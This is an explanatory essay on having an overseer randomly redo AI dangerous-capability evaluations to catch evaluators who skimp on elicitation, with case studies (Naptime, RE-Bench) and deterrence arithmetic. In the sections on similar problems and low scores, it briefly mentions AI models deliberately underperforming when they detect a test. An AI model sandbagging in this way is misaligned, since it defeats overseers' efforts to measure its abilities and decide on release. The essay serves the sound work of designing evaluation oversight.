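# Randomly redoing AI evaluations to check whether evaluators tried hard enough

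## AI evaluations and what it means to redo one

Random re-performance is a proposed way to check the work of people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies and governments rely on these tests, called evaluations, to judge whether a model is safe to release. An evaluation can miss an ability because the evaluators did not try hard to bring it out, and later events may never reveal the mistake. Under the proposal, an overseer redoes a random sample of finished evaluations with stronger methods and penalizes the original evaluator if the results differ widely without an innocent explanation.

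An evaluation is generally a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it more briefly as "a set of tasks presented to a model". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote the document as guidance for outside testers.

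### One evaluation from start to finish

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the testing of an existing model into four steps: assess the threat, design stand-in tasks, try to get the model to do them, and respond if it succeeds. For hacking, someone first has to decide which harm to test for and who would cause it. A petty criminal who wants to get into a hospital's network needs different help than an intelligence service does, and a test built around the criminal may have little bearing on the threat from the intelligence service.

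To test whether a model could break into a hospital's network, the evaluator builds a practice network, hides a string of text in it, and checks whether the model can retrieve the string. Barnett and Thiergart call such stand-ins proxy tasks and point out that evaluators who use them assume a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the real task. That assumption would be false for a model that could get into the hospital by a route the practice network lacks.

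Then the evaluator has to get the model to perform. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and a plain question typed into a chat window seldom does it. The techniques listed in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute) include:

- prompts that push the model to plan or to split up the task
- tools such as a command line
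- generating many answers and keeping the best
- software that guides the model through repeated steps
- several copies of the model criticizing one another

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to draw out its capabilities. UK AISI cites research that found gains from elicitation comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. It also describes elicitation as part science and part craft.

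An evaluator can also try too hard, adjusting prompts until the model does well on particular tasks, and may then be measuring the adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises setting aside a handful of tasks for free experimentation, roughly 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent that the evaluator doesn't use until the final, reported run.

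The choice of scoring rule can change an evaluation's result. Suppose the model retrieves the hidden string on one attempt in ten. Averaged over attempts, it scores 10 percent. If the evaluator instead allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the model passes about 65 percent of the time. Both figures are accurate, but the second would matter more to an attacker willing to keep trying.

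Last, the evaluator compares the score with a threshold and reports "found" or "not found". If the result is "found", the developer may delay the release or add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse hacking requests. If it is "not found", the release usually goes ahead. Barnett and Thiergart explain the reasoning behind this: if evaluators could not make the model do well on the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. That inference is fair only if the evaluators tried properly.

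### Who does the work and who can see it

The proposal involves three parties. The developer is the company that built the model. The evaluator runs the evaluation and reports the result, and may be a team inside the developer or an outside firm, nonprofit or government institute. The overseer redoes a sample of evaluations and can impose consequences on the evaluator. Developers and evaluators already exist, and the proposal would add an overseer with both of these powers.

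The developer has the model, the training data and all its own test results, while an outside evaluator sees only what the developer shares. When OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, it promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code and stored versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

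Only the evaluator knows how hard it tried. An overseer starts from the written report, and reports have included little information about effort. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they disclosed details of the evaluation, using a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.15 for the procedure, 0.35 for the access, computing power, time and money available to the evaluator, and 0.15 for how the evaluator was chosen and paid. These grades measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, but a reader of such reports has little evidence for judging effort.

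### Two causes of a low score

A model that fails the hacking test may be bad at hacking, or it may be good at hacking but have had poor prompts, no command line, and three attempts when it needed thirty. (Models can also underperform on purpose when they detect a test, which is a separate problem.) *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what the model can do, never an upper bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how the tester elicited them is a claim about only one testing configuration.

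The mathematics in Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much rides on this. Let q₁ be the chance that one run of a testing procedure brings out harmful behavior from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If n independent runs bring out nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

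With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, values Kaur uses for illustration, one clean run multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1/9. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 50 percent should now put it at 10 percent. If the evaluator makes only a token effort, q₁ might drop to 0.2 (an invented figure) while q₀ stays at 0.1. The report after a clean run would still read "not found", but the result would multiply the odds by 0.89, lowering the chance from 50 percent to only 47 percent.

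Elicitation takes money and skilled time, so an evaluator saves both by making only a token effort. An evaluator shirks when it knowingly puts in less effort than it agreed to and was paid for, but reports as if it had done the full work. The developer that commissioned the test will often welcome a "not found" result and has little reason to ask how the evaluator reached it.

### Why later events rarely expose a miss

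A bad AI evaluator is harder to catch than a bad roofer, whose customers find out when it rains. An ability the evaluator missed does harm only if somebody discovers it, wants to use it and succeeds. That may never happen, or it may happen years later, after the developer has replaced the model and the people who tested it have changed jobs.

Safeguards can also hide mistakes in an evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that developers may make a model decline certain requests if it looks very capable in a field such as biology or hacking. If an evaluator misses a model's skill in biology but the developer adds those refusals anyway, out of caution or because of some other finding, the refusals prevent the harm that would have shown the evaluation was wrong.

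Waiting for harm can be treated as a test, but by Kaur's formula it is a weak one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a missed ability would lead to visible harm in 2 percent of years, and that a model without the ability never causes any. Each year without harm then multiplies the odds of a miss by 0.98, so an overseer could wait a decade and learn less than from a single competent rerun.

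Users might show soon after release that a model can do more than its developer reported, but a criminal who discovers this has good reason to keep quiet. If the discovery becomes public, the evaluator can reply, sometimes truthfully, that nobody knew the technique behind it at the time of the test.

An evaluator might face no consequences even if a system it passed caused an obvious disaster. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, says it is almost entirely unresolved who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell from outside whether a company is equipped to do this work. An evaluator's reputation may therefore have little to do with how often it is right.

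### Redoing the work

Auditors of company accounts also have to judge work they did not watch, and one way they do this is to redo it. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence for audits of US public companies, defines reperformance as "the independent execution of procedures or controls that were originally performed by company personnel". For example, if a clerk matched invoices against deliveries, the auditor matches the same invoices again.

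In AI, re-performance means independently carrying out an evaluation again. The overseer can do this in two ways. A like-for-like rerun follows the evaluator's declared method to check whether it yields the reported result. A stronger rerun uses more or better elicitation than the evaluator did, and can reveal abilities the first attempt missed. The auditor with the invoices does a like-for-like rerun. An overseer worried about weak effort needs the stronger kind, because an evaluator can declare a weak method and follow it faithfully.

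Reading the evaluator's records, which PCAOB calls inspection, is different from redoing the evaluation. It takes little effort and is worthwhile when the records are good. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs and to note which settings they tried and dropped, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. If the contract promised thirty attempts and the log contains three, the shortfall is clear without a rerun. But no log shows what a better prompt would have brought out, and an evaluator who expects the log to be read can fill it with useless attempts. PCAOB holds that evidence an auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

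A new reader can rescore the transcripts of an evaluation and catch marking errors, but can't learn more from them than the test recorded. Kaur cites the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, under which no rescoring or regrouping of a result can add evidence that the test did not produce. If the model never got into the practice network in any transcript, it will appear unable to get in, no matter who reads them.

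Scientific replication comes closest because it involves running the test again. But its purpose is to check whether a finding holds, and a team whose result fails to replicate suffers some embarrassment but no agreed penalty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly describes "replication testing" of evaluations as a way to confirm that results are accurate and build confidence in them. It warns that reruns take a lot of time and computing power, that they may need a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, and that models vary from run to run. Firm promises to replicate evaluations are also scarce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25 percent on third-party replication because it found no explicit commitment to it outside of deeper assessments that the company itself may request.

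### The proposal

The evaluator files its report without knowing whether anyone will check it. The overseer then picks evaluations at random. It does a stronger rerun of each, on the same version of the model where possible, and compares the two results. It sets aside any part of the difference that noise, better methods or changes to the model can explain. The rest is the unexplained gap. If that gap is large, the overseer flags the evaluation and the evaluator receives a penalty.

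Random selection can catch shirked evaluations that picking suspicious cases would miss. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who replicate evaluations today mostly choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A shirked evaluation can easily be none of these, since a token effort tends to produce an unsurprising "not found" far below the threshold. The PCAOB also notes that auditors cannot project what they find in hand-picked items onto the whole population.

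In this invented example, one evaluator does 40 evaluations a year, and an overseer checks its work on the following terms.

| Quantity (all figures invented) | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one evaluation at full effort | | $100,000 |
| Cost of one evaluation at token effort | | $40,000 |
| Saving from shirking on one evaluation | g | $60,000 |
| Probability that the overseer redoes a given evaluation (sampling rate) | p | 0.2 |
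| Cost of one redo | | $150,000 |
| Chance that a redo flags a shirked evaluation that missed something effort would have found | d | 0.7 |
| Chance that a redo flags an evaluation done with full effort | f | 0.05 |

On average, the overseer redoes eight evaluations a year, at a cost of $1.2 million. The evaluator spends $4 million a year if it does all 40 evaluations properly, and would save $2.4 million by shirking on all of them. It has to weigh that saving against the penalty, F, whose size depends on the other numbers. A redo costs more than the original evaluation because it involves more elicitation. It still catches only seven in ten misses, since the redo can fail too, or can find a gap small enough to be mistaken for noise. It also sometimes flags honest work, because two careful teams can get different results from the same model.

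The 0.7 applies only if the model has a dangerous ability that evaluators could miss. If it has none, full effort and minimal effort will normally both lead to a result of "not found", and there is no missed ability to find by redoing the evaluation.

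## What counts as shirking by an evaluator

An overseer that finds an ability the evaluator missed still has to decide whether the evaluator shirked. The evaluator shirked only if it put in less effort than agreed, knew this, and still reported the work as complete.

Suppose a developer pays for thirty attempts at each of twenty hacking tasks, with prompts refined by an expert. The evaluator is shirking if it makes only three attempts per task with a stock prompt and reports "not found under the agreed protocol".

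The evaluator would not be shirking if it had made all thirty attempts and its expert had worked the full hours but wasn't very good. The developer would have a poor test, but the evaluator would have done the work it was paid for. An agreement can also deliberately ask for little effort. UK AISI points out that attackers differ in skill, knowledge and computing power, so a test meant to represent an unskilled criminal might rightly use plain prompts.

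It would also not be shirking if a faulty setting had stopped every task after three attempts and nobody had noticed. The evaluator may have been careless, and may owe the developer a new test, but it did not choose to save money by running fewer attempts. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* similarly allows that AI companies' exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. An evaluator that suspects a fault and avoids checking is a harder case, but it should probably be treated as if it knew, since otherwise evaluators could escape blame by not checking.

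Finally, the evaluator could have stated in its report that it made three attempts instead of thirty, and readers could have discounted the result. Anthropic disclosed a similar shortcut in its system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic did not run the hardest hacking challenges because the model had solved 13 of 23 easy ones and 4 of 13 medium ones.

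Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains a more recent example. After publication, a better check for cheating found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the test. This lowered the score from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. Anthropic disclosed this shortcut in the card's changelog, along with the fact that it had re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent setup.

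### Similar problems with other causes

An evaluator that favors its client may do all the agreed work and then choose a lenient threshold or draw a kinder conclusion than the scores support. Redoing the test would not reveal this, because the score itself is fine. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety work, complains mostly about conclusions. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes four biology tests of OpenAI's o3 model. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI judged that it was not quite able to give novices meaningful help with biological threats, and did not explain why. The missing explanation doesn't prove bias, but more elicitation would not show how OpenAI reached its conclusion.

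Inventing results also fits the definition of shirking, since the evaluator knowingly skips work and reports it as done. In the ordinary case, though, the shirker's three attempts really happened. Fabrication probably deserves a heavier penalty, and it is easier to expose because the logs will be missing or fake and even a like-for-like rerun may contradict the made-up number.

A model can also underperform on purpose, however hard the evaluator works. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks its field's tests for covert abilities are weak because models probably notice they are being tested, evaluators may not draw out enough of the models' abilities, and models might hold back deliberately. If an overseer then brought out the ability by fine-tuning the model, the gap between the overseer's result and the evaluator's would look the same as if the evaluator had been lazy.

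### Project Naptime

Outsiders have sometimes redone or rechecked an evaluation on their own initiative. The clearest case is from 2024 and involves models that are now long out of date.

That April, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. In the part on exploiting software flaws, a model reads the code of a small program and has to find an input that makes the program misbehave. In the buffer overflow tests, for example, an input that is too long spills into neighboring memory and changes a value there. The models did badly, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that they "aren't likely to disrupt" attack and defense in their current state.

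Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, then redid two groups of these tests with a harness called Naptime, whose release *HonestCyberEval* (2024) dates to June 20. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who built Naptime, objected that Meta's prompt made the models answer in a fixed format with no room for reasoning. Naptime let the model look through the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether an answer worked, for up to 16 steps per attempt.

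Glazunov and Brand reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows and from 0.24 to 0.76 on advanced memory corruption, where the model has to crash a more complicated program. Both buffer overflow scores are from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but the advanced memory corruption scores are from two different models. The 0.76 is from GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 must be from another model. The following results are all for GPT-4 Turbo.

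| Method | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Google, one attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Meta's prompt with better crash detection, one attempt | – | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 (with better crash detection) |
| Naptime, one attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts, after removal of an easy unintended solution | – | 0.55 |

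Google reproduced Meta's numbers when it followed Meta's method, so rerunning the evaluation the same way would have found nothing wrong. On buffer overflows, Google's new harness, Naptime, accounts for most of the gain. The memory corruption result is less dramatic than the headline suggests, because better crash detection doubled the score before Naptime added anything, and some of the programs had a flaw that made them easy to crash. On the repaired tests, GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.12, with Meta's prompt and one attempt, to 0.55.

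The gap in these figures is large, but it doesn't show that Meta shirked. Nobody had hired Meta to do more. Bhatt and colleagues stated that they used default settings and were not trying to evaluate models comprehensively, and nothing in their paper suggests they knew how much tools would add. Their mistake was inferring the models' abilities from a weak test. Their conclusion may still have been right, since Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they would matter to the daily work of security researchers.

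A month later, Meta replied in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which credited Naptime with showing that tools improve results, said that Meta's own test still used a plain prompt, and left tools to future work. Another Meta paper from that July, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), used the older challenges to report that Llama 3 did no better at finding and exploiting flaws than common non-AI tools. By then Meta knew that its method could understate what a model can do, but Wan and colleagues disclosed the weakness, so this still wasn't shirking. A penalty for shirking can't stop an evaluator from openly using a weak method. To prevent that, an overseer would need a minimum standard of elicitation.

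### Where an evaluator can save effort

Naptime also gives an idea of what different kinds of effort are worth.

| What the evaluator skimps on | What more of it did in one case | What could expose the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | By Stein-Perlman's account, Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts | Logs, or either kind of rerun |
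| Token budget (how much text the model may process) or number of steps | Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.60 to 0.76 on memory corruption with 32 steps instead of 16 | Logs, or either kind of rerun |
| Quality of the harness | GPT-4 Turbo went from 0.02 to 0.71 on buffer overflows in one attempt | A stronger rerun |
| Fine-tuning | Naptime did not use it | Logs, or a stronger rerun if the overseer can fine-tune the model |
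| Expert time | One added sentence in the prompt took Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as high as 0.72 on buffer overflows | A stronger rerun |
| Reading transcripts | Glazunov and Brand found the unintended solution, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 | A second reading of the transcripts |

A contract can specify thirty attempts or a certain number of tokens, but it's much harder to specify a good prompt. In its checklist, UK AISI asks evaluators to fix glaring failures, use suitable tools and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, but it treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that are still developing. An evaluator that wants to save money unnoticed would therefore do best to cut expert time, because its logs would look much the same if it spent a morning on prompts instead of two weeks.

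A stronger rerun might catch that, though not with every model. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime, so a rerun would have found almost no gap if an evaluator had skimped on the harness for this model. Some techniques can even lower scores. Asterisk reports that Google's PaLM model often did worse when prompted to reason in steps, although most models do better. If a report doesn't include a popular technique, that is therefore weak evidence of laziness.

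An evaluator who skips the transcripts can report a score that is too high or too low. Glazunov and Brand read the transcripts and noticed that smaller models seemed not to realize they had to exploit a flaw, which made their scores too low. They also found the easy crash, which had made scores too high. An overseer that reruns a test without reading the transcripts could repeat both mistakes and conclude that the original evaluator did good work.

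### The RE-Bench comparison

RE-Bench is a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a modified version of four of them. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's work. The model averaged 0.24, and its predecessor, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 0.21. But according to Stein-Perlman, METR had earlier gotten a score of 0.51 from the older model on the same four tasks. If so, switching from Anthropic's testing to METR's raised the score about ten times as much as switching to the newer model did.

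In this case, Stein-Perlman compared two published numbers, and nobody reran the evaluations. He assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse but allowed that there might be "a fine reason" for the difference. In a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he added that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not investigated it. He also noticed that Anthropic had run one task only four times, even though scores varied a lot from run to run.

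Anthropic does warn in its system card that its scores are "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it says it aimed to reduce. The table of contents of its next card, for Claude 4, lists no section on RE-Bench. Stein-Perlman's post quotes no reply from the company.

Again there is a large gap, though a less certain one, and no evidence that Anthropic knowingly did less than it should have. It isn't clear what the company had agreed to do, because a developer that tests its own models writes its own protocol and can change it. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic once planned to count a software task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, but later averaged over single attempts. The card discloses this change, so it was not shirking, but an overseer could not tell which version Anthropic had agreed to follow. Evaluators could avoid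 this problem by filing their protocol with the overseer before they start.

The warning about infrastructure also gives readers rather little information. A useful disclosure would let them work out the direction and rough size of a shortcut's effect on the result. Anthropic told readers not to compare its scores with METR's, but didn't tell them that METR's were more than twice as high for the older model. How large a gap must be to mean anything is a separate, statistical problem. The tasks also no longer separate the best models from experts as they once did. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists a score of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6 on a pass-or-fail version of METR's runs.

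### Three hard cases

All three cases are invented and use the contract for twenty tasks with thirty attempts each.

In one case, the evaluator runs out of money after twelve tasks and says so on the first page of its report. This isn't shirking, even if the evaluator planned its spending badly. The developer should treat the other eight tasks as untested. If the evaluator had written "not found" in the summary and mentioned the untested tasks only in an appendix, an overseer could fairly say that it had reported the work as complete.

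In another case, the model fails so badly in its first five attempts at a task that the evaluator sees no point in going on. It reports "not found" and lets the reader assume it made thirty attempts. This is shirking, even though the evaluator believes the result and is quite likely to be right. The agreement called for thirty attempts because a few early failures can be misleading. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will fail five in a row 59 percent of the time, but thirty in a row only 4 percent of the time. The evaluator could have avoided the problem by agreeing on a stopping rule in advance. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet says that in hacking tests, the company moves on to the hardest challenges only if the model solves medium ones in certain categories within thirty attempts, or if experts judge that the model would greatly help unsophisticated attackers.

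In the remaining case, the contract promised the evaluator a version of the model without safety refusals and permission to fine-tune it, but the developer provides only the ordinary public version. The evaluator spends all the agreed hours testing that version and finds nothing. If it reports the restriction, it has done nothing wrong. If it omits the restriction to please the developer, the report is misleading, but the fault is closer to bias than to shirking, because the evaluator saved no effort. The evaluator would be shirking if it used the poor access as an excuse to stop early, kept the fee and said nothing. If an overseer redid the evaluation with full access, it would find the same gap between its results and the evaluator's in all three situations, so it needs a record of what the developer provided before it blames the evaluator.

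### Would a nonprofit shirk?

Some of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits whose staff took the job because they worry about dangerous AI. They want to find dangerous abilities and would consider it a failure to miss one. They may not depend on developers for money either. METR, for example, announced support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding program, in October 2024. On this view, an overseer who redid their evaluations would spend a lot to catch shirking that hardly ever happens, and would insult the people most likely to do the work well.

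Dedicated staff at a nonprofit are less likely to cheat for money, but they can still be overworked or overconfident. Cutting a test short frees the nonprofit's few experts to work on a model that worries them more, so stopping at five attempts because the answer seems obvious might even feel responsible. A nonprofit may also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and it faces the same pressure from release dates as any other evaluator.

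Nobody seems to have measured how often nonprofit evaluators shirk. The two historical cases don't help because both concern companies testing their own models, and outsiders picked them because the results looked odd. Auditors in other industries have skipped measurements that clients paid them to make, but that is weak evidence about nonprofits in AI. Better evidence would come from comparing the attempts and hours that nonprofits promised with those in their logs, and from checking whether the logged numbers drop as a deadline approaches. Random reruns of work by nonprofits, companies and government institutes would show whether nonprofits have smaller gaps between original and rerun results than the others do. Confidential staff surveys could reveal whether evaluators stopped early in ways that logs would not show.

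The answer matters for honest evaluators too. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator shirks on only one of its 40 evaluations in a year, and that evaluation misses something. The overseer has a 14 percent chance of redoing and flagging it (0.2 × 0.7). It would also flag an average of 0.39 of the 39 honest evaluations (39 × 0.2 × 0.05). Nearly three-quarters of its flags would fall on honest work, so an overseer that penalized every flag would mostly be punishing honest work.

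## How often to check and how much to penalize

An evaluator that cares only about money will stop shirking once it expects to lose more in penalties than it saves on work. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) uses this kind of reasoning to build a general theory of law enforcement. It assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. In this theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits, so an enforcer can deter them by raising either the chance of punishment or its severity.

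### The deterrence condition

In Becker's basic model, only offenders face penalties. An overseer that redoes evaluations will flag some honest work, so honest evaluators risk penalties too.

Take a single evaluation, which the overseer redoes with probability p. An evaluator that made a full effort expects to lose p × f × F, which is the chance of a redo times the chance of a false flag times the penalty. An evaluator that shirked saves g but expects to lose p × d × F. Honesty pays if the gap between these expected losses is at least as large as the saving:

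p(d − f)F ≥ g

In the invented example, g is $60,000 and d − f is 0.65. At a sampling rate of 0.2, the penalty therefore has to be at least $60,000 / (0.2 × 0.65), or about $462,000.

| Sampling rate (p) | Smallest penalty that deters shirking (F) | Redos per year | Cost of redos per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.85 million | 2 | $300,000 |
| 10% | $923,000 | 4 | $600,000 |
| 20% | $462,000 | 8 | $1.2 million |
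| 31% | $300,000 | about 12 | $1.85 million |
| 100% | $92,000 | 40 | $6 million |

If the evaluator can lose at most $300,000 when it is flagged, the overseer has to redo about 31 percent of the evaluations. Even if the overseer redid every evaluation, the penalty would have to be larger than the $60,000 saving, because redos are not perfectly accurate.

The penalty needed to deter shirking also depends on how well a redo distinguishes shirked work from honest work. If d fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the penalty at a 20 percent sampling rate would have to rise from $462,000 to $1.2 million. If redos flagged both kinds of work equally often, no penalty would deter anyone. An overseer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with a few careful redos than with many cheap ones. How far the overseer can raise d or lower f is a statistical question.

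An honest evaluator still expects to lose about $4,600 per evaluation at p = 0.2, or $185,000 a year. Its fee has to cover this loss, or honest evaluators will leave the business. Checking less often doesn't reduce the loss, because the penalty has to rise as the sampling rate falls. With the smallest penalty that deters shirking, the honest evaluator's expected loss is g × f / (d − f), which is the same in every row of the table.

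### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that the evaluator is risk neutral, meaning that it cares as much about a 1 percent chance of losing $462,000 as about a certain loss of $4,620. A small nonprofit would probably fear the 1 percent chance more. Becker showed that raising the penalty deters risk-averse people more than raising the chance of punishment by the same percentage, and that the opposite holds for people who like risk. He read early statistics on US felonies as a sign that criminals generally like risk. An evaluator close to bankruptcy might also act as if it likes risk, since it has little left to lose.

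It also assumes that the evaluator knows p, d and f. Suppose the overseer redoes 20 percent of evaluations and charges $462,000 per flag, but the evaluator believes the rate is 5 percent. The evaluator will expect shirking to add only $15,000 in penalties, so it will shirk. An overseer with no track record might have this problem for years, which is a good reason to publish the sampling rate and the results of past redos.

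Effort is also rarely all or nothing. An evaluator might do most of the work but skip the second week of writing prompts. Suppose (again with invented figures) that this saves $15,000 and raises the chance of a flag after a redo from 5 to 10 percent. At p = 0.2, deterring this shortcut would take a penalty of $1.5 million, over three times the penalty needed to deter a token effort. Small shortcuts can be harder to deter than large ones because a redo is less likely to reveal them.

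The penalties in the table rest on the most generous assumption, that every shirked evaluation missed something. Often there was nothing to miss, so the penalties are too low for most real situations, unless conscience and reputation, which the condition ignores, provide enough additional deterrence.

### Why one flag should not end the contract

Under a simpler rule that ends an evaluator's contract after a single flag, the overseer would fire about a third of its honest evaluators every year. An honest evaluator has a 1 percent chance of a flag on each evaluation, so its chance of at least one flag in a year of 40 evaluations is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percent. The rule would also catch nearly all habitual shirkers. An evaluator that shirks on all 40 evaluations has a 14 percent chance of a flag on each, so its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.86⁴⁰, or 99.8 percent.

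The rule is also bad at deterring shirking. Suppose an evaluator with any flags at the end of the year loses a contract worth a fixed sum, and loses nothing more for further flags. To deter it from shirking on just one of its 40 evaluations, the contract has to be worth about $683,000. This is more than the $462,000 fine per flag because the evaluator may already be losing the contract over a false flag on another evaluation. To deter it from shirking on all 40, the contract has to be worth about $3.6 million, because the evaluator loses nothing more after the first flag. If the contract is worth only $683,000, an evaluator that shirks on everything saves $2.4 million and expects to lose only about $455,000 more than an honest one.

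Economists call this a problem of marginal deterrence. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of a thief who would be executed for stealing $10 and so might as well steal $10,000. The paper credits the point to George Stigler.

The overseer could instead end the contract only after several flags.

| Flags in a year that end the contract | Chance that an honest evaluator loses it | Chance that an evaluator shirking on everything loses it | Loss needed to deter shirking once | Loss needed to deter shirking on everything |
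|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 99.8% | $683,000 | $3.6 million |
| 2 | 6% | 98% | $1.7 million | $2.6 million |
| 3 | 0.7% | 93% | $9.0 million | $2.6 million |

Requiring two flags is clearly better than requiring one. It protects most honest evaluators, and a contract worth $2.6 million is enough to deter both occasional and constant shirking. Requiring three flags protects honest evaluators almost completely but does little to deter an evaluator from shirking its first few evaluations, since one that shirks once will hardly ever get two more flags by accident.

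These figures assume that the evaluator decides at the start of the year how often to shirk. If it hears about flags as they happen, it can adjust as the year goes on. Under the two-flag rule, an evaluator with no flags and one evaluation left can shirk on that one without risking a penalty. The overseer could prevent this by counting flags over a rolling period instead of a calendar year.

Fining the evaluator for each flag avoids most of these difficulties because every additional shirked evaluation adds the same amount to its expected fines. A false flag also costs the evaluator money instead of putting it out of business. As a backstop, the overseer could still end the contract of an evaluator that gets three or four flags. But the evaluator has to be able to pay the fines, and one that shirked on every evaluation would get 5.6 flags a year on average and owe about $2.6 million.

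### Why not check rarely and fine heavily?

The overseer pays for redos but not for fines, so it could save money by checking very rarely and setting a very large fine. If it redid one evaluation in a thousand, it would do one redo every 25 years, at an average cost of $6,000 a year, and the condition would still hold if the fine were $92 million.

Becker reached this conclusion himself for offenders who are risk neutral or risk averse. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a short proof for the risk-neutral case. If a fine is below the maximum, the authority can raise it and inspect less often so that the expected fine stays the same. People behave as they did before, but enforcement costs less, so the original fine can't have been the best.

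Employers mostly don't follow this advice, although they could do so more easily than governments because constitutional limits on punishment don't bind them. Dickens and colleagues found that in 1983 about 7 percent of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Companies also tended to look at every expense claim, at least briefly, instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely. There are several good reasons for this, and most apply to evaluators.

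One problem with large fines is that people can't pay more than they have. Kaplow and Shavell take a person's wealth as the upper limit on the fine. Shavell had earlier called this the judgment-proof problem. Someone who can't pay for the harm they cause has too little reason to prevent it. An evaluator with $2 million in the bank would treat a $92 million fine as a $2 million fine. If one in a thousand evaluations were redone, shirking would add only $1,300 to its expected penalties and save it $60,000. A large company could create the same problem by doing its evaluations through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

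Heavy fines also harm honest evaluators. With a $92 million fine, an honest evaluator would still lose an average of $4,600 per evaluation, but the loss would come as a ruinous bill on one evaluation in 20,000. A risk-averse evaluator would want a much higher fee to accept this, and some good evaluators would refuse the work. In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people.

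Dickens and colleagues doubt that false accusations explain much of what employers spend on monitoring, because an employer could reserve the huge penalty for a method that never implicates the innocent, even if that method rarely catches shirkers. An overseer of AI evaluations has something close to such a method, since it can check the evaluator's logs for fewer attempts than the report claims. A gap between two test scores is much weaker evidence of shirking. The overseer could therefore reserve its heaviest penalties for false statements that the records prove, and impose smaller ones for unexplained gaps.

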